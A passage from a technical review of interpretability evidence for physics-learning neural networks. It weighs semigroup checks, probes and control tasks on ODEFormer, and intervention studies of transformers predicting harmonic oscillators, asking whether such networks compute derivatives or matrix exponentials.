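Some checks require neither the true equation nor a conservation law. If a model can predict any length of time ahead, a forecast of two seconds should agree with two successive forecasts of one second. This is the semigroup property. Shikhman (2026), in *Semigroup Consistency as a Diagnostic for Learned Physics Simulators*, measured violations of it in convolutional networks and Fourier neural operators. The size of the violations correlated with the error in long predictions (rank correlation 0.635). Shikhman also points out that a perfectly consistent model can solve the wrong equation.

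The modified equation explains why this check cannot detect a numerical scheme. The Euler solution of x' = −x with a step of 0.1 follows 0.9^(t/0.1). This function has the wrong decay rate but is consistent, since advancing by 0.1 twice and advancing by 0.2 once both multiply x by 0.81. In a stronger example from Flouris, the Euler method solves the equation for steady rotation with a step of 0.25. The modified equation is wrong by 12%, but its semigroup error is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

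Trained models behaved the same way. For data from four solvers of an oscillator, the semigroup error varied by less than 4%, while tests of energy and structure separated the Euler method from an accurate solver by a factor of 65,000. The semigroup error did detect models whose form prevented them from representing a consistent evolution.

### One map, several computations

When the solver is known and the network can represent it, these tests identify the network's input-output map very precisely. The agreement to three decimal places in Patel's experiment would be hard to explain unless the networks had learned their solvers' numerical errors. This agreement is much stronger evidence than a matching order of accuracy or a successful probe.

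The precision does not extend to how the network computes the map. At Patel's step size, the upwind scheme can calculate the new value as

uⱼ − ½(uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁) or ½uⱼ + ½uⱼ₋₁.

The formula on the left subtracts half of a finite difference from the present value, while the one on the right averages two samples without computing a difference. We cannot distinguish them by nudging inputs or feeding in waves, so a network trained on the upwind scheme might contain no derivative estimate even if α = 1.000.

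The networks in the solver comparisons were not transformers either. Flouris's models have readable coefficients, so there is little difference between their input-output map and their computation. In a transformer, many arrangements of heads and layers can produce the same effective stencil. Gao and colleagues showed that researchers can measure a transformer's response to waves, and Patel's design adds the comparison with two solvers that Gao's study lacks. Combining the two methods would require only new training data and would show whether transformers copy numerical schemes as faithfully as the other architectures do.

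## Observational evidence: does ODEFormer differentiate its input?

Input-response tests do not show how a network computes its output, so researchers also study attention patterns and hidden states. Barez and colleagues call the evidence correlational if researchers only record these internal states without changing them. One such study looked for differentiation inside ODEFormer, a transformer that takes samples of a trajectory and outputs a differential equation that could have produced them.

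Differentiation would be a sensible step in this task because, once the slope at every sample is known, the problem reduces to finding a function f that maps each value to its slope. *ODEFormer* (d'Ascoli, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compares the model with eight other methods, seven of which require finite differences as input. ODEFormer receives only times and values, so if it uses slopes, it has to compute them itself.

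### How ODEFormer encodes a trajectory

ODEFormer has 86 million parameters and two main parts. A four-layer encoder turns the samples into hidden states, and a deeper decoder attends to those states as it generates an equation one token at a time. The decoder produces 50 candidate equations by default, and ODEFormer returns the one whose trajectory best fits the samples.

d'Ascoli and colleagues trained the model on about 50 million random examples with up to six variables. They solved each equation at 50 to 200 evenly spaced times between 1 and 10. They then added noise of up to 10% of each value and deleted up to half of the samples. The data came from an adaptive fifth-order solver, so training did not favour a forward difference in the way that Euler-generated data would.

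ODEFormer represents each number as three tokens, for its sign, its first four significant digits and its power of ten. For example, 0.8415 becomes +, 8415 and E-4. A small feed-forward network merges the tokens for a sample's time and values into a single hidden state.

This rounding is much finer than the 100 equal bins considered earlier. For sin t near t = 1, it adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.00003. A central difference with h = 0.1 turns this into a slope error of 0.0002, smaller than the truncation error of 0.0009. The times are also rounded. With 200 samples, the outer samples of a central difference are about 0.09 apart, and rounding changes this gap by about 0.45%. Neither error would prevent the network from differencing its input.

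The tokens are a bigger obstacle. The numbers 0.9999 and 1.000 are almost equal but share only the sign token, while 1.234 and 0.1234 differ only in the power of ten. The network has to learn the value each combination of tokens represents before it can subtract one sample from another.

The encoder also has no positional information apart from the sample times, so an attention head cannot simply look one position back. It can, however, favour samples with times close to its own. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of learned scores. If the score that position i gives to sample j is (2tᵢtⱼ − tⱼ²)/τ², the weights are proportional to

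exp(−(tᵢ − tⱼ)²/τ²),

because the missing tᵢ² is the same for every j and cancels. Such a head averages the samples within roughly τ of its own time. If one head centres its average slightly earlier and another slightly later, a later layer can subtract the two averages to obtain a smoothed slope. A short stencil is arguably harder to build in this architecture, because a head would have to pick out the nearest sample on each side whatever the spacing.

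### The AI Safety Camp study

Valentin Slepukhin and Ayo Akinkugbe led a team that studied ODEFormer at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. The project summary in *ai safety camp 10 outputs* describes the results as intermediate.

The team hypothesised that ODEFormer's encoder computes a numerical derivative of the trajectory, and that its decoder then tries out functions f(x) until one matches the derivative closely enough, as measured by R². They also considered that ODEFormer might instead classify equations by broader patterns, such as periodicity and long-term behaviour.

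They tested the first part on the logistic equation, x' = Ax(B − x), which describes growth that levels off at B. Its solution is an S-shaped curve,

x(t) = B/(1 + e^(−AB(t − t₀))),

which is steepest at time t₀. The team plotted attention after multiplying each weight by the size of the vector that it transmits, so samples that attract attention but contribute little do not stand out. In one encoder head (layer 2, head 7, counting from zero), attention fell mostly on the steep part of the curve. When the team made the curve much steeper, ODEFormer failed to find the equation and the attention patterns turned into noise.

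The team then trained linear probes on the encoder's hidden states. The probes recovered the time of the steepest slope but not the slope's value. The team suggested that they may have used too little data, or that the network may store the digits and the power of ten separately, which would make the value hard for a linear probe to recover. They considered the derivative hypothesis unconfirmed because they had tested only one equation and because a network could locate the steep region without computing derivatives everywhere.

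The second part had even weaker support. The team trained probes to predict the R² between the input trajectory and the trajectory of ODEFormer's predicted equation. They expected the last decoder layer to give the best predictions, but an earlier one did, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Most of the R² values were close to 1, so the probes had few poor fits to learn from. The team concluded that the hidden states offered little evidence that ODEFormer compares the two trajectories by R².

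However, this result is weak evidence about whether ODEFormer differentiates its input. In the procedure d'Ascoli and colleagues describe, selection by R² happens after the decoder has generated complete candidates. The decoder therefore does not need to compute R² itself, and a network that differentiates its input could easily fail this probe.

The team also tested whether ODEFormer solves two-variable linear systems by finding their eigenvalues, which determine whether solutions grow, decay or oscillate. They generated 10,000 systems and kept the 2,732 that ODEFormer reconstructed well. Probes recovered the eigenvalues less accurately than the equations' coefficients, which counts somewhat against this idea. But the coefficients are part of the output, so the network has to represent them at some point whatever method it uses.

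Finally, the team trained sparse autoencoders, which decompose hidden states into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The team expected some features to correspond to derivatives, but the most active features had no clear mathematical meaning and changed little across systems. This is weak evidence against ODEFormer representing derivatives explicitly, because a sparse autoencoder may split a continuously varying quantity among many features.

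### Locating a steep region without differencing

The slope of a logistic curve is Ax(B − x). For fixed A and B, it depends only on the current value x and is largest at x = B/2, midway between the two plateaus. A head that gives more weight to values near this midpoint therefore also gives more weight to the steepest samples, even if no layer has computed a slope.

Finding the time of the steepest slope does not require differencing either. Suppose a curve falls from 1 to 0 between times 1 and 10 and is steepest at time 4. It spends about a third of the period near 1 and the rest near 0, so its average height is about 1/3. Uniform attention computes such an average directly, and a linear probe can then recover the time as 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4.

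The average contains almost no information about how steep the curve is. The slope at the midpoint is −0.5 when the exponent's rate AB has size 2 and −1 when it has size 4, but the formula gives times of 4.001 and 4.000 for these two curves. A network that stored only the average would therefore match the team's finding that the time can be recovered but the value cannot.

The same combination is possible in a network that differentiates. Finite differences give a slope at each sample, and finding the largest slope requires a further comparison across all samples. A hidden state could therefore contain its own sample's slope without containing the maximum. A more direct test would be to train the probe to predict each sample's slope from the hidden state at that sample.

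The table below compares explanations of the findings on logistic curves.

| Finding | ODEFormer estimates slopes from the samples (A or B) | ODEFormer uses the equation or a proxy (C or D) |
|---|---|---|
| One head favours steep regions | Earlier layers compute slopes, and the head favours large ones. | The head favours values midway between the plateaus. |
| Probes recover the time of the steepest slope | The network locates the largest slope. | The time follows from the average height, or from the inferred equation and a known value. |
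| Probes do not recover the steepest slope's value | No hidden state contains the maximum, or the network stores it in a nonlinear form. | The average height does not contain it. If the network has inferred A and B, the value is AB²/4, which a linear probe may be unable to compute from them. |

These findings don't distinguish a short stencil from a smoothed derivative, and they don't rule out hypothesis C. ODEFormer's task is to identify the governing equation, so its hidden states might well contain A and B before they contain any slope. The attention pattern collapses on very steep curves, which fits hypotheses C and D slightly better, because a network that takes differences should detect large slopes easily. But if the curve crosses from one plateau to the other between two samples, every method loses most of the information about the slope.

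### Control tasks for probes

A probe has its own parameters and can learn patterns that the network does not use. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore proposed comparing a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task, which only the probe can learn. In language research, a control task might assign a random label to each word in the vocabulary. The hidden states contain no information about these labels beyond the identity of the word, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. On one grammatical task, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

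The time and value of a slope are numbers instead of labels, so they need a slightly different control. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) randomly shuffles the target values among the examples, trains the probe again, and reports

1 − (error on the real targets)/(error on the shuffled targets).

If a probe's typical error in predicting the time of the steepest slope is 0.2 with the real targets and 2.0 with shuffled ones, its score is 0.9. A score near 0 means that training on the real targets makes the probe barely more accurate than training on shuffled ones.

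Shuffling detects memorisation but not derivative proxies. It breaks the connection between the slope's time and the curve's average height, so a probe that relies on the average would do well on the real times and badly on the shuffled ones. The probe would score highly even though no part of the network had computed a derivative.

A better control for this purpose preserves the suspected proxy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control with language models. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a run with written reasoning into a run without it will lead to the correct answer. Copying states from early in the reasoning succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels only among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed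 this control in all 50 cases tested, so the hidden states contained information about success beyond their position.

For ODEFormer, a researcher could shuffle slopes only among samples with nearly the same current value. If the probe predicts the real slopes better than the shuffled ones, the hidden states contain information about the slope beyond what the current value provides. The curves must come from equations with different A or B, because otherwise samples with the same value also have the same slope and shuffling changes nothing. This control would rule out that the probe relies only on a copy of the current value, but not that the model infers the equation and gets the slope from it.

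Another useful comparison is with an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. The proposed test repeats the whole analysis on B networks with random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)/(B + 1).

When none of 19 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/20, or 0.05. An encoder with random weights still averages information across samples, so a probe might recover the time of the steepest slope from it. The AI Safety Camp team did not report control tasks or results from untrained networks, so it is unclear how much of their probes' success depends on what ODEFormer learned.

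A probe that passes these controls does not show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. In another experiment, the team trained probes to distinguish exponential growth or decay, x' = ax, from the equation x' = ax². The probes were almost perfect throughout the decoder, but ODEFormer reconstructed only 40% of the exponential trajectories with an R² of at least 0.5. The information was therefore present in many cases where the model failed to write an adequate equation.

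van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, found a similar gap in a related transformer that writes formulas for numerical data. They used interventions to identify circuits, meaning sets of components that the model needs to write a particular operation such as sin or log. They then trained probes on ten components inside each circuit and ten outside it. Accuracy was usually higher inside, but it was also high outside, and only log showed a statistically significant difference. The circuits contained between 40% and 78% of the model's components, so a striking pattern in one ODEFormer head may be a small part of a much larger computation.

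### Noise and missing samples

ODEFormer's behaviour on noisy data provides another kind of evidence, because noise should quickly spoil its equations if the model relied on slopes from a short stencil. *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that avoid this problem by fitting a neural network to the trajectory and differentiating the fitted curve, which is a version of hypothesis B.

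For a value near 1, 5% noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. With 200 samples between times 1 and 10, the samples are 0.045 apart, and the noise gives a central difference a slope error of 0.78. A quantity that rises by 1 over the whole period has an average slope of only 0.11. Fitting a straight line to 15 neighbouring samples reduces the slope error about twelvefold, to 0.066.

d'Ascoli and colleagues tested ODEFormer on ODEBench, a collection of 63 equations with one to four variables. A prediction passed if its trajectory matched the noiseless original with an R² above 0.9. ODEFormer had the highest average pass rate of all the methods, and its advantage grew with noise and missing samples. The competing methods could choose the order of their finite differences and could smooth the data with a 15-sample Savitzky–Golay filter. However, they also searched for equations in other ways,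 so the comparison does not isolate the quality of their slopes.

d'Ascoli and colleagues show these results in graphs. Hübers, Mauel and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Inference Models for Ordinary Differential Equations*, give percentages for 61 of the equations and compare ODEFormer with their own model, FIM-ODE. FIM-ODE receives the change in value between neighbouring samples and the time between them, whose ratio is a forward difference. It outputs f as a neural network instead of a formula.

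| Model | No noise | 5% noise | 5% noise, half the samples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODEFormer | 63.1% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| FIM-ODE | 84.4% | 75.4% | 72.1% |

The percentages match counts out of 122, or two trajectories per equation, so ODEFormer succeeded on only two fewer trajectories with 5% noise. This stability is hard to reconcile with relying on individual central differences. FIM-ODE, which receives differences as input, lost more accuracy, as one might expect, but it was also trained on less noise (up to 6%, compared with 10% for ODEFormer).

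FIM-ODE's results also show that a network can start from short differences and still work on noisy data. When a later layer averages neighbouring differences, most of their noise cancels. With 200 samples and 5% noise, for example, a single forward difference has an error of about 1.56. The average of all 199 forward differences equals the last sample minus the first, divided by 9, and has an error of 0.008. That average is too coarse to describe most curves, but averaging over shorter stretches gives a smoothed slope. ODEFormer's stability is therefore evidence against a short stencil without later smoothing, but not against a smoothed derivative.

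Separate evidence from missing samples makes it very unlikely that ODEFormer uses a stencil with weights fixed in advance. When half the samples are missing at random, only about half of the remaining gaps are one step long, and fixed weights give the wrong slope across the others. Yet ODEFormer's pass rate on noiseless data was 63.9% with half the samples missing, slightly higher than with all of them. ODEFormer could still divide by the actual gap, because it receives the sample times.

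The pass rates may overstate ODEFormer's robustness, because the final selection keeps the best of many candidates and can hide errors in the others. On 10,000 synthetic trajectories, d'Ascoli and colleagues found that noise harmed accuracy more than missing samples did. *MDBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for finding equations, reports that ODEFormer's equations became more complex as noise increased, so some of them may have fitted the noise. The pass rate on new starting points, which is a better test of the equation, was only 27.9% without noise and 25.4% with 5% noise.

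### Training a model to predict derivatives

*DDOT* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second decoder to ODEFormer's design. The two decoders share an encoder. One writes the equation, and the other predicts the slope at every sample. Chang and colleagues calculated the correct slopes for training by putting the sampled values into the true equation, not by differencing. If the encoder learns to encode slopes accurately, the decoder that writes the equation can use that information too.

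On ODEBench, DDOT's average pass rate across six noise levels was 4.58 percentage points higher than ODEFormer's on the original trajectories and 1.62 points higher on new starting points. The reported rates are multiples of 1/62, so these gains amount to about three and one of 62 systems, respectively. On new starting points, ODEFormer was slightly better without noise (21.0% against 19.4%), but DDOT was better at 5% noise (24.2% against 19.4%).

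The gain suggests that slope prediction is a useful training task, but it is weak evidence about whether ODEFormer itself computes slopes. Extra training on slopes might help less if ODEFormer already computed them accurately, but an additional task can improve a network for other reasons, such as by giving it a target at every sample instead of only one equation per trajectory. According to the published descriptions, the models also differ in decoder depth and length of training. Chang and colleagues did not report results for DDOT without its second decoder, so their results can't show whether slope prediction alone caused the gain.

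The gain also does not show that DDOT differences its input. Its training slopes are exact values of f(x), and the second decoder could produce slopes by inferring the equation and evaluating it at each sample, as in hypothesis C. But DDOT would be easier to test than ODEFormer because it outputs its slope estimates. A researcher could measure the stencil and noise gain of those estimates directly, without a probe that might do the subtraction itself.

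## Intervention evidence: transformers predicting a harmonic oscillator

The probes on ODEFormer did not show whether the network uses the information they decode, which interventions can test. *How Do Transformers Model Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) combined probes with interventions to find out which of three numerical methods a transformer uses to predict an oscillation. The networks received velocities as well as positions, so they did not need to differentiate anything. But the study, like a claim that a network uses finite differences, depends on inferring that a network runs a method from a hidden state that matches one of the method's intermediate quantities.

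### The task

A harmonic oscillator is a system such as a mass on a spring, in which the restoring force grows in proportion to the displacement. It obeys

x'' + 2γx' + ω²x = 0,

where ω is the natural frequency and γ the damping. In the main experiments γ was zero, so the oscillation never died away. Each of the 5,000 training series contained the position and velocity at 65 evenly spaced times, and the network learned to predict the next pair. The frequency varied between π/4 and 5π/4, and the step size h varied from zero to one full period of the oscillation. The network received neither number and had to infer what it needed from earlier observations.

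Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers on this task, with one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 numbers. All had one attention head per layer and received raw numbers instead of tokens. The networks also predicted oscillations at frequencies outside the training range, and they became more accurate as the context grew.

Combining position and velocity into a single state s = (x, v) turns the equation into s' = As, with

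A = [0, 1; −ω², −2γ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows of the matrix.

### Three methods and their intermediates

| Method | Prediction of the next state | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Σ αⱼ sₙ₋ⱼ + Σ βⱼ (Ah) sₙ₋ⱼ | Ah |
| Taylor expansion | (I + Ah + (Ah)²/2 + … + (Ah)ᵏ/k!) sₙ | (Ah)ʲ, tested with j = 3 |
| Matrix exponential | e^(Ah) sₙ | e^(Ah) |

A linear multistep method combines several past states with their derivatives, using fixed coefficients α and β. The Taylor method uses only the present state but adds higher derivatives, each of which requires another multiplication by A. The matrix exponential is the sum of the Taylor series with all its terms, so it gives the exact next state whatever the step size. Without damping it equals

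e^(Ah) = [cos ωh, sin(ωh)/ω; −ω sin ωh, cos ωh].

Suppose ω = 1, h = 0.5 and the current state is (1, 0). The Euler step, the simplest case of both approximate methods, predicts (1, −0.5). A Taylor method that stops at the third power predicts (0.8750, −0.4792), and the matrix exponential gives the true next state, (0.8776, −0.4794).

### Four criteria from linear regression

Kantamneni and colleagues developed their criteria on a simpler problem. Each series consisted of pairs (x, y) that obeyed y = wx, and the network had to predict y for a new x. The hidden slope w is the intermediate. The undamped oscillator contains the same problem, because its acceleration is −ω² times its position.

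A network can solve this problem without computing w. Given one example (x₁, y₁) and a new input x₂, it could calculate w as y₁/x₁ and multiply by x₂, or it could calculate x₂/x₁ and multiply by y₁. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained 25 transformers and probed them for w and its powers. Most of the larger networks encoded w linearly, a few encoded w², and the smaller ones often encoded neither.

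They then ran the regression in the opposite direction, predicting the hidden state from w and w². This "reverse probe" measures how much of the hidden state's variance the intermediate explains, and it can also generate a hidden state for any chosen w. For every series, they replaced the real hidden state with the one generated for w = 0.5, then divided the network's output by x to get the slope it now used. The replacement fully succeeded in 4 of the 25 networks, partly succeeded in 5 and failed in 16. In networks that encoded w², the outputs corresponded to slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected, since the two have the same square.

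Kantamneni and colleagues drew four criteria from these experiments:

1. If a network uses a method, its hidden states encode the method's intermediate.
2. If a network uses a method, its predictions improve when it encodes the intermediate better.
3. A network uses a method if and only if the intermediate explains almost all the variance of some hidden state.
4. A network uses a method if and only if changing the intermediate in its hidden states changes the output as the method predicts.

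They describe criteria 1 and 2 as correlational evidence, criterion 3 as weak causal evidence and criterion 4 as strong causal evidence.

### Results for the undamped oscillator

The matrix exponential scored highest on every criterion.

| Measurement | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the intermediate (R², best network) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
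| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Hidden-state variance explained (best network) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The last row comes from an intervention that left the parameters unchanged. Kantamneni and colleagues calculated the correct intermediate for each series, generated a hidden state from it with the reverse probe, and inserted that state into the network. If the network could still predict the oscillation, the generated state contained enough of the information it needed. When the intermediates came from the matrix exponential method, 18 of the 25 networks did better than guessing, compared with 11 for each of the other methods.

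In another intervention, they changed the step size used to calculate the intermediate but not the input series. A network that relies on the intermediate should then predict the next state as if the observations were further apart or closer together. Hidden states generated from the matrix exponential gave the most accurate predictions for the changed step size, even in the network whose hidden states were best explained by the other two intermediates. Changing the frequency instead of the step size gave similar results.

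"Better than guessing" is a weak test. For the study's training ranges, always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of about 0.7, while the network whose hidden states the matrix exponential explained best had an error of 0.00035. That network could pass even if the replacement multiplied its error a thousandfold. The size of the errors is better evidence than the pass rate, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that the matrix exponential's replacements worked best by an order of magnitude.

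The correlations between encoding and performance are also hard to interpret, because network size could affect both. The 0.78 in the table is well above the competing values, but it is the best result among 25 networks and is arguably too low to count as explaining "almost all" of the variance.

### Synthetic hidden states

The networks may use only the matrix exponential, e^(Ah), and encode the other two intermediates as a by-product. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues generated synthetic hidden states from e^(Ah) alone and probed them for the other intermediates. The encoding and explained-variance scores came close to those of the trained networks. The scores for the other two methods are therefore not evidence that the networks use them. Liu and colleagues found a similar overlap between force and orbit geometry in their planetary networks.

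The overlap arises because all three intermediates depend on the same two numbers, ω and h. Without damping, and with θ = ωh for the angle by which the oscillation advances per step,

(Ah)³ = −θ² · Ah and e^(Ah) = cos θ · I + (sin θ/θ) · Ah.

Within the training range, any one of the three matrices determines the other two, except when θ is exactly half a turn, so a sufficiently flexible probe would recover all three equally well. The linear probes compare how closely each matrix matches the form the network uses to store ω and h. This is informative, but it does not compare three different computations.

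A useful further control would reverse the synthetic experiment by assuming that a hidden state contains only a linear copy of Ah. A linear probe would then recover cos θ with an R² of zero, because cos θ has no linear correlation with either non-zero entry of Ah over the training range. The average R² over the three distinct entries of e^(Ah) would be 0.35, far below the measured 0.84. A plain linear encoding of Ah is therefore unlikely to explain the matrix exponential's score, which supports Kantamneni and colleagues.

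However, the by-product explanation is also incomplete. If a hidden state encoded only a linear copy of e^(Ah), the average R² would be 0.41 for the non-zero entries of Ah and 0.51 for those of (Ah)³. The trained networks scored 0.66 and 0.67, so they may encode e^(Ah) partly in a nonlinear form, or encode something else as well.

### An uneven comparison

Two features of the tests favoured the matrix exponential regardless of what the networks compute. First, without damping, e^(Ah) has three distinct entries and the other intermediates have two, so its reverse probe had an extra variable to explain the hidden states. Second, the test used only (Ah)³ for the Taylor method, but a Taylor method that stops at the third power also needs Ah and (Ah)². A network could also combine the powers in advance and store the single matrix I + Ah + (Ah)²/2 + (Ah)³/6. That matrix has three distinct entries,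 like the exponential, and would have been a fairer comparison.

The other feature concerns the intervention on the step size, h, which Kantamneni and colleagues multiplied by random factors centred on 1. If a series has a step of 0.9 periods, a factor of 1.5 gives a step of 1.35 periods. The matrix exponential repeats every period, so its value is the same as at 0.35 periods, which the training data covered. But the entries of Ah become 1.35 times the largest the network encountered at that frequency, and those of (Ah)³ about 2.5 times. The hidden states generated from them may fail simply because they lie outside the training range. Restricting the new step sizes to at most one period would remove this advantage for the matrix exponential.

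### Other exact methods

Even a perfect score for e^(Ah) would not show how the network obtained it. The matrix e^(Ah) is the exact rule that takes one state to the next, so any accurate predictor has to reproduce its effect. The network does not receive A or h, and it could find the rule without computing an exponential, by using linear regression to fit the matrix M in sₙ₊₁ = Msₙ to the observations. On noiseless data, three successive states are normally enough to determine M, which equals e^(Ah).

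A network that takes differences could get the same score. The change between successive observations is

sₙ₊₁ − sₙ = (e^(Ah) − I) sₙ.

If the network subtracts neighbouring observations, fits a matrix to these differences and adds the predicted change to the present state, its intermediate is e^(Ah) − I. This gets the same linear probe score as e^(Ah), the intermediate of a network that doesn't compute differences, because the probe's constant term absorbs the identity matrix.

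Another exact method needs even less information. Without damping, every solution satisfies

sₙ₊₁ = 2 cos θ · sₙ − sₙ₋₁.

This rule requires only cos θ, one of the entries of e^(Ah). It was not among the three candidates because its coefficient depends on the series, whereas a linear multistep method has fixed coefficients. Duthé and colleagues studied the damped version in a transformer with one attention head and two past positions of a single oscillator as input. For a stiff spring, the correct coefficients were −0.44 and −0.98, and the network reproduced the motion. For a softer spring, they had opposite signs, so the network needed a second head. Duthé and colleagues compared the coefficients of the network's rule with those of the physical system, so they did not need to find an intermediate in the hidden states.

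Slightly changing the previous state sₙ₋₁ and measuring how the prediction changes could distinguish this two-term rule from a one-step matrix. After a long context, the network should have a stable estimate of the parameters, which such a small change hardly affects. The prediction then stays nearly the same if the network multiplies the present state by a matrix, but shifts by the same amount as sₙ₋₁ in the opposite direction if it uses the two-term rule.

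### What a successful replacement implies

The fourth criterion claims that an intervention will succeed if the network uses the method, and that a successful intervention proves the network uses it. Kantamneni and colleagues' own experiments give reason to doubt the first claim. A replacement can fail because the reverse probe does not capture how the network stores the intermediate, or because the replacement removes other information that later layers need. The 7 networks that did no better than guessing in the matrix exponential intervention may therefore still use that method.

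Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, provide evidence against the latter claim. They studied nine pretrained forecasting models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3, on series with known parameters such as the slope of a trend. They changed one parameter of the input and measured how much of the correct change appeared in the forecast. The median score was 0.46, where 1 matches a reference forecaster that knows the governing law. Three models changed their forecasts in the wrong direction when the trend's slope changed, although linear probes recovered that slope almost perfectly.

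Yang and colleagues then calculated, for each input, a change to the hidden state that should produce the correct change in the forecast. These edits worked for every combination of model and parameter, with a median score of 1.00. But changing the input itself moved the hidden states in directions almost unrelated to the edits, with a median cosine similarity of 0.028. The later layers could produce the right response, but normally did not. Yang and colleagues therefore state that a successful edit does not show that the model naturally uses the edited direction.

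The oscillator interventions are stronger evidence than the edits by Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues calculated their edits from the desired forecast, so the edits were likely to work. Kantamneni and colleagues fitted the reverse probe to natural hidden states without using the network's output, which left them much less freedom to find a replacement that works. Their success makes it likely that the networks use information about ω and h in roughly the form of e^(Ah), but it does not prove that the networks use the matrix exponential method.

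A generated hidden state may also differ from any the network produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such differences with three common intervention methods. In their geometric example, natural states fill a disc of radius 1, and combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The difference does no harm if later layers ignore it. But Grant and colleagues also constructed networks in which an unnatural state activated a pathway that real inputs did not use, and the output still confirmed the hypothesis.

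A reverse probe can produce hidden states unlike the network's natural ones because it returns the average hidden state for a given intermediate. Even in the best network, that average left out 22% of the natural variance. A researcher could measure how far the generated states lie from the nearest natural ones, and add the missing variation back from real series with similar parameters. If the intervention still works, its effect is less likely to depend on a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

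A more specific intervention would change only one entry of the matrix. Suppose the present state is (1, 0) and the network stores cos θ = 0.5. If the network multiplies the state by the stored matrix, raising only that entry to 0.8 should raise the predicted position by 0.3 and leave the predicted velocity unchanged. If the network instead computes θ from the stored values and recalculates the other entries, both predictions would change. This test is more precise, but it makes the hidden state less natural because no real oscillator has the altered matrix.

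### Damped oscillations and noise

The results were much weaker when Kantamneni and colleagues trained new networks on underdamped oscillations, which keep swinging as they die away. The matrix exponential's encoding score fell from 0.84 to 0.54, and the variance it explained fell from 0.78 to 0.16. The linear multistep method had nearly the same results, at 0.51 and 0.15, while the Taylor method had 0.25 and 0.11. All three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variance. Kantamneni and colleagues did not report intervention results for these networks, so their strongest evidence covers only the undamped case.

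They suggest three possible reasons. The networks may use a method outside the three candidates. The motion may become easier to predict as it dies away, so a less precise method is enough. Or the intermediates may be harder to encode, since they have more distinct entries when there is damping. The encodings became weaker later in each series, as the oscillation decayed, which supports the second explanation.

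The near tie between the linear multistep method and the matrix exponential has a simpler explanation. The damped series had at least 13 samples per period, so θ was at most 0.48. For steps this small, e^(Ah) is close to I + Ah. In the undamped formula, for example, sin θ/θ is between 0.96 and 1, so the off-diagonal entries of the two matrices differ by at most 4%. Linear probes can therefore hardly distinguish the two methods, whichever one the network uses. This does not explain why both scores were so low.

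Networks trained only on underdamped motion also predicted overdamped motion, in which the mass returns to rest without oscillating. Kantamneni and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks use a numerical method, because the formulas for the two kinds of motion look quite different. The result is good evidence that the networks did not just memorise a formula for underdamped curves. However, a network that fits a matrix M to the observations would also generalise to overdamped motion, since both kinds of motion follow a rule of the form sₙ₊₁ = Msₙ.

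Kantamneni and colleagues used only noiseless data, which they list as a limitation. With exact observations, a network can estimate M from a few states or from the whole context and get the same answer. With noisy observations, the two estimates would differ, because only the one from the whole context would average out much of the noise. Noise would also help to identify the two-term rule. If the parameters are already known and ω = 1, multiplying the latest state by e^(Ah) leaves the standard deviation of independent noise unchanged, while the two-term rule roughly doubles it at θ = 0.5.

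### The missing order test

Kantamneni and colleagues trained on many step sizes but did not report how the error depended on step size. This dependence should differ greatly between the Taylor method and the matrix exponential. A Taylor method that stops at the third power omits (Ah)⁴/24 and all later terms. Without damping, (Ah)⁴ equals θ⁴ times the identity matrix, so the error after one step is approximately θ⁴/24 times the size of the state. Halving the step should divide this error by 16. The matrix exponential has no truncation error, so its error should stay near the floor at every step size.

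The table below gives the predictions for ω = 1 and a state of length 1. The calculation adds the squares of the truncation error and an assumed random error floor of 0.02, which is close to the typical error of the network with a mean squared error of 0.00035.

| Step h | Samples per period | Taylor truncation error | Taylor total error | Matrix exponential total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.82 | 3.82 | 0.020 |
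| 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.264 | 0.265 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 7.9 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 15.7 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

On logarithmic axes, the Taylor method's total error would have a slope of about 3.9 between the two coarsest steps and 3.3 between the next two, before levelling off at the error floor. The matrix exponential would give a horizontal line. A two-step Adams–Bashforth method, a common linear multistep method, has a one-step error of about 5θ³/12, so its slope would be close to 3 above the floor.

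The coarse steps are already strong evidence against the Taylor method. Only about 16% of the training series had θ below 1. At a step of one full period, a third-power Taylor method misses the next state by 40 times the state's length, and getting this error below 0.02 requires powers up to the eighteenth. A network with a mean squared error of 0.00035 over the whole training range cannot be using a low-order Taylor method throughout. Kantamneni and colleagues make a milder version of this argument, noting that the approximate methods are accurate only for small steps.

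The order test would be more useful for checking whether a network switches to an approximation when the steps are small. It could not single out the matrix exponential, because regression on past states and the two-term rule are also exact and would give the same horizontal line. A real network's error floor may also vary with the step size, so a consistent fourth-power slope would be better evidence of truncation than a rise in error alone.

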